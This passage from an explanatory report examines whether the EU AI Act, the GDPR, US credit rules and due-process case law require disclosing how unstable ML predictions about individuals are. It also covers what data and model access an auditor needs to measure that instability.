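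A few public tools show some of the uncertainty in an individual prediction. Riley and colleagues describe CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59 per cent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 69 per cent. IMPACT, another calculator for brain injury, gives a single estimate with no interval.

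## Legal duties and the access an audit needs

Developers rarely publish how stable their models' decisions about individuals are. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's 2024 AI Act gives developers a legal reason to measure this stability.

### "Specific persons" in the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to *high-risk* AI, which includes systems that assess credit or screen job applicants, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and some on the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

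Frohnapfel and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission has told the bodies drafting technical standards that this means the ability to perform the system's task, and that the share of correct predictions is only one possible measure.
2. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to document the system for the authorities, including its accuracy for "specific persons".
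3. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, which must cover performance regarding "specific persons" when appropriate.
4. If about equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, none of them can decide that case reliably. The conflict ratio is therefore one way to report performance for that person.

The full wording gives the argument less support. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Annex 4* both refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote them. The full phrase could mean kinds of people, such as applicants over 60.

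The timing of the documents favours that reading. A provider writes them before it sells the system, when it can't know who will apply for a loan. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and the Act's lack of criteria for choosing which individuals to assess. The Act also uses similar words elsewhere for a target population. The amended Article 4, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires staff training to take account of the "persons or groups of persons" on whom the organisation will use the system, and nobody would expect a training course to consider each future applicant.

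On the other hand, "persons" adds little if "groups of persons" already covers every kind of person, and Article 4 lacks the word "specific". Even if the phrase includes individuals, the word "or" suggests that a provider could comply by reporting only on groups. No court has interpreted these provisions, because they don't apply yet.

The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and agreement between models doesn't show that a system has this ability. A provider that reported only the conflict ratio would miss applicants whom all the models wrongly refuse.

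Frohnapfel and colleagues sometimes write that the Act requires performance information for individuals and sometimes that this information "might" be included. They propose that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for everyone affected, and that deployers involve a person in high-conflict cases. They acknowledge that the advice to deployers goes beyond current law. Technical standards will largely determine what providers have to measure, since a provider that follows them is presumed to comply.

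The text more firmly supports a narrower duty, because Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe limitations of performance and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. If a provider has found that retraining often reverses its model's decisions about self-employed applicants, and that these decisions are also less accurate, it would have difficulty justifying leaving that out of the instructions. But Article 13 doesn't require the provider to retrain the model to check for such problems.

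### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses, while medical devices come under the later date. So as of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Articles 11, 13 or 15.

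If a lender puts a model into service before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a provider can keep supplying further units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A lender could argue that retraining on newer records leaves the design unchanged, even though the new model may decide some cases differently. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

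### What a person can demand about one decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the AI Act's right to an explanation. For most Annex III systems, the right covers a decision that a deployer bases on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender could do this by telling the applicant that the model's score fell below the threshold, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that high debt was the main reason for refusal. The lender would not have to say what a model trained on other records would have predicted.

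It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right applies anyway, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

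The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

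The Court went further in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that disclosing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual varies the customer's own features and holds the model fixed, so it would not reveal whether the score depended on ten loans from one branch in the training data.

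Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it can still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. Article 86 clearly adds coverage of decisions that aren't fully automated, such as a loan officer's decision based partly on a score. The GDPR may also change, since a separate package of amendments to it was still awaiting final approval when the law firm Garrigues published *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

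**US adverse-action notices.** Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and saying that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary says one way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, a calculation that also holds the model fixed.

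If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The applicant can't use these rights to check other borrowers' records in the training data. Black and colleagues found that similarly accurate credit models relied on largely different features, so the reasons given in an accurate notice can depend on which model the lender happened to train.

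None of these rights entitles a person to know whether other training data would have changed the decision. The GDPR's right to contest comes closest, because an applicant could ask for reconsideration by offering evidence that it would have. But the applicant would need someone with access to the model and its data to produce that evidence.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

In the United States, constitutional due process requires fair procedures when the government takes away a person's liberty or property. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects the arbitrariness of machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness, including due process. In a paper included in the dissertation, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa urge lawyers to consider all the outcomes a learning procedure could have produced, not only the one it did. If half of those outcomes favour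 the person, the authority can point to a rule, but it can't cite any fact about the person to explain why this version of the rule was the right one.

How much access a person gets to a model can depend on what a court thinks they need to check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, although the company that developed it kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and reasoned that the defendant could check the answers and public records about himself that were used to calculate the score.

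A federal court in Texas took a different view in 2017, when Houston teachers challenged performance scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The school district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. Because the company's method was secret, teachers had no meaningful way to verify their own scores, and the court allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. The parties later settled. The court recognised that one person's score can depend on data about others, which people can't discover by checking their own files. But the case concerned errors and secrecy, so it doesn't establish that instability alone violates due process.

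Due process generally binds public bodies but not private lenders. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman go further in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), arguing that an arbitrary decision is not morally wrong in itself except in special circumstances. They are more concerned when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because one arbitrary result can then shut a person out of many opportunities.

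Suppose an applicant applies to five lenders, and 55 per cent of possible models would refuse the application. If each lender trains its own model on independent data, the chance that all five refuse is 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. If they all use the same model, it is 55 per cent. If they all use large ensembles that decide by majority vote and are trained on the same credit-bureau records, it is close to 100 per cent, because a majority of each ensemble will almost certainly vote to refuse. Voting makes each lender's decision more repeatable, but here it also makes the applicant more likely to get no loan.

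Spreading arbitrariness across decision-makers helps a person only if they can apply elsewhere. A prisoner can't apply to a second parole system, so the due-process objection is strongest for parole decisions. Creel and Hellman's argument also implies that an auditor who retrains one lender's model needs to compare decisions about the same applicants across lenders as well, because retraining one model doesn't show whether an applicant would be refused everywhere.

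### What each method requires

| What the auditor holds | Who usually has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Query access to the deployed model | Deployer and provider | Tests of the person's own features |
| Query access to comparable models | Provider, if it kept any | Conflict ratio, self-consistency |
| Training data only | Provider or data supplier | Checks for scarce or inconsistent similar cases |
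| Model weights only | Provider | Rescoring on other hardware, gradients of a new person's prediction |
| Weights and training data | Provider | RUE, influence functions, a first search for a reversing set |
| Training data and learning procedure | Provider | Bootstrap, datamodels, TRAK, removal and retraining |
| Training data and checkpoints | Provider, if it saved them | SOURCE |
| The full training run, with data order and random choices | Provider, if it logged them | MAGIC |

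An auditor cannot measure prediction instability by querying a single model, however many queries they make, because every answer comes from a model trained on the same data. A hospital or lender that buys its model may have only query access, and an applicant usually has just the decision letter.

Retraining requires the whole learning procedure but not the original model's weights. To use the influence function, an auditor needs those weights and the gradient of each training example, but not the code that ran the training. Confirming a reversing set requires both kinds of access.

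Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest storing a small number of alternative models, which the provider would train on resampled data. A deployer could then calculate the conflict ratio for a new applicant without seeing any training records. But because the provider chooses the models, it could supply 100 that barely differ, which would make every decision look stable. An independent auditor could guard against this by choosing the resamples and watching a few of the training runs.

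A provider can also share a summary of the data. The sandwich estimator of a prediction's variance uses the training examples only through the matrix H⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹, which combines their gradients and curvature. For a logistic regression with 127 coefficients, one for each feature in Koh and Liang's hospital data, the provider would share a 127-by-127 table of numbers instead of 20,000 patients' records. With that table and the model's weights, an auditor could estimate the variance for any new patient, but couldn't trace it to particular records or confirm that the hospital had calculated the table correctly.

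### Privacy, trade secrets and official access

Attribution results are the hardest to share because they refer to other people's records. Telling a refused applicant which three loans decided the case could reveal those borrowers' debts and defaults. The GDPR gives people access to data about themselves, but their right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. An auditor can often avoid the problem by naming a branch or a year of records instead, as long as the group is large enough that nobody can identify its members.

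Sharing gradients instead of records protects the records only partially. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from gradients alone. Trained models can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, so giving an auditor 100 stored models carries some risk too.

The AI Act's new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. But no other party may access data processed under this exception, and the provider must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. So if a lender used such data to compare how unstable its predictions were across ethnic groups, an outside auditor could not rerun the comparison on the same records.

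Companies also treat model weights, training code and purchased data as trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, so the authority may see much more than the applicant does.

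Public authorities have the strongest access under the AI Act. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their tasks. They can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. The EU's AI Office can also order a company to retain data, and can appoint independent auditors, for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company or are part of a very large online platform, so a bank's credit model would normally fall to a national authority.

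An applicant can complain to the authority, which could in principle retrain the model on resampled data. But the authority enforces the Act, which sets no limit on how often retraining may reverse a decision. Most Annex III providers, including lenders, also assess their own compliance, so no outside body examines the model before its first use.

The documents may also lack detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in annual turnover can now use a simplified form. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but that duty does not expressly cover the training data, checkpoints or random seeds. By the time someone complains, the provider may have deleted what the auditor would need to retrain the model.
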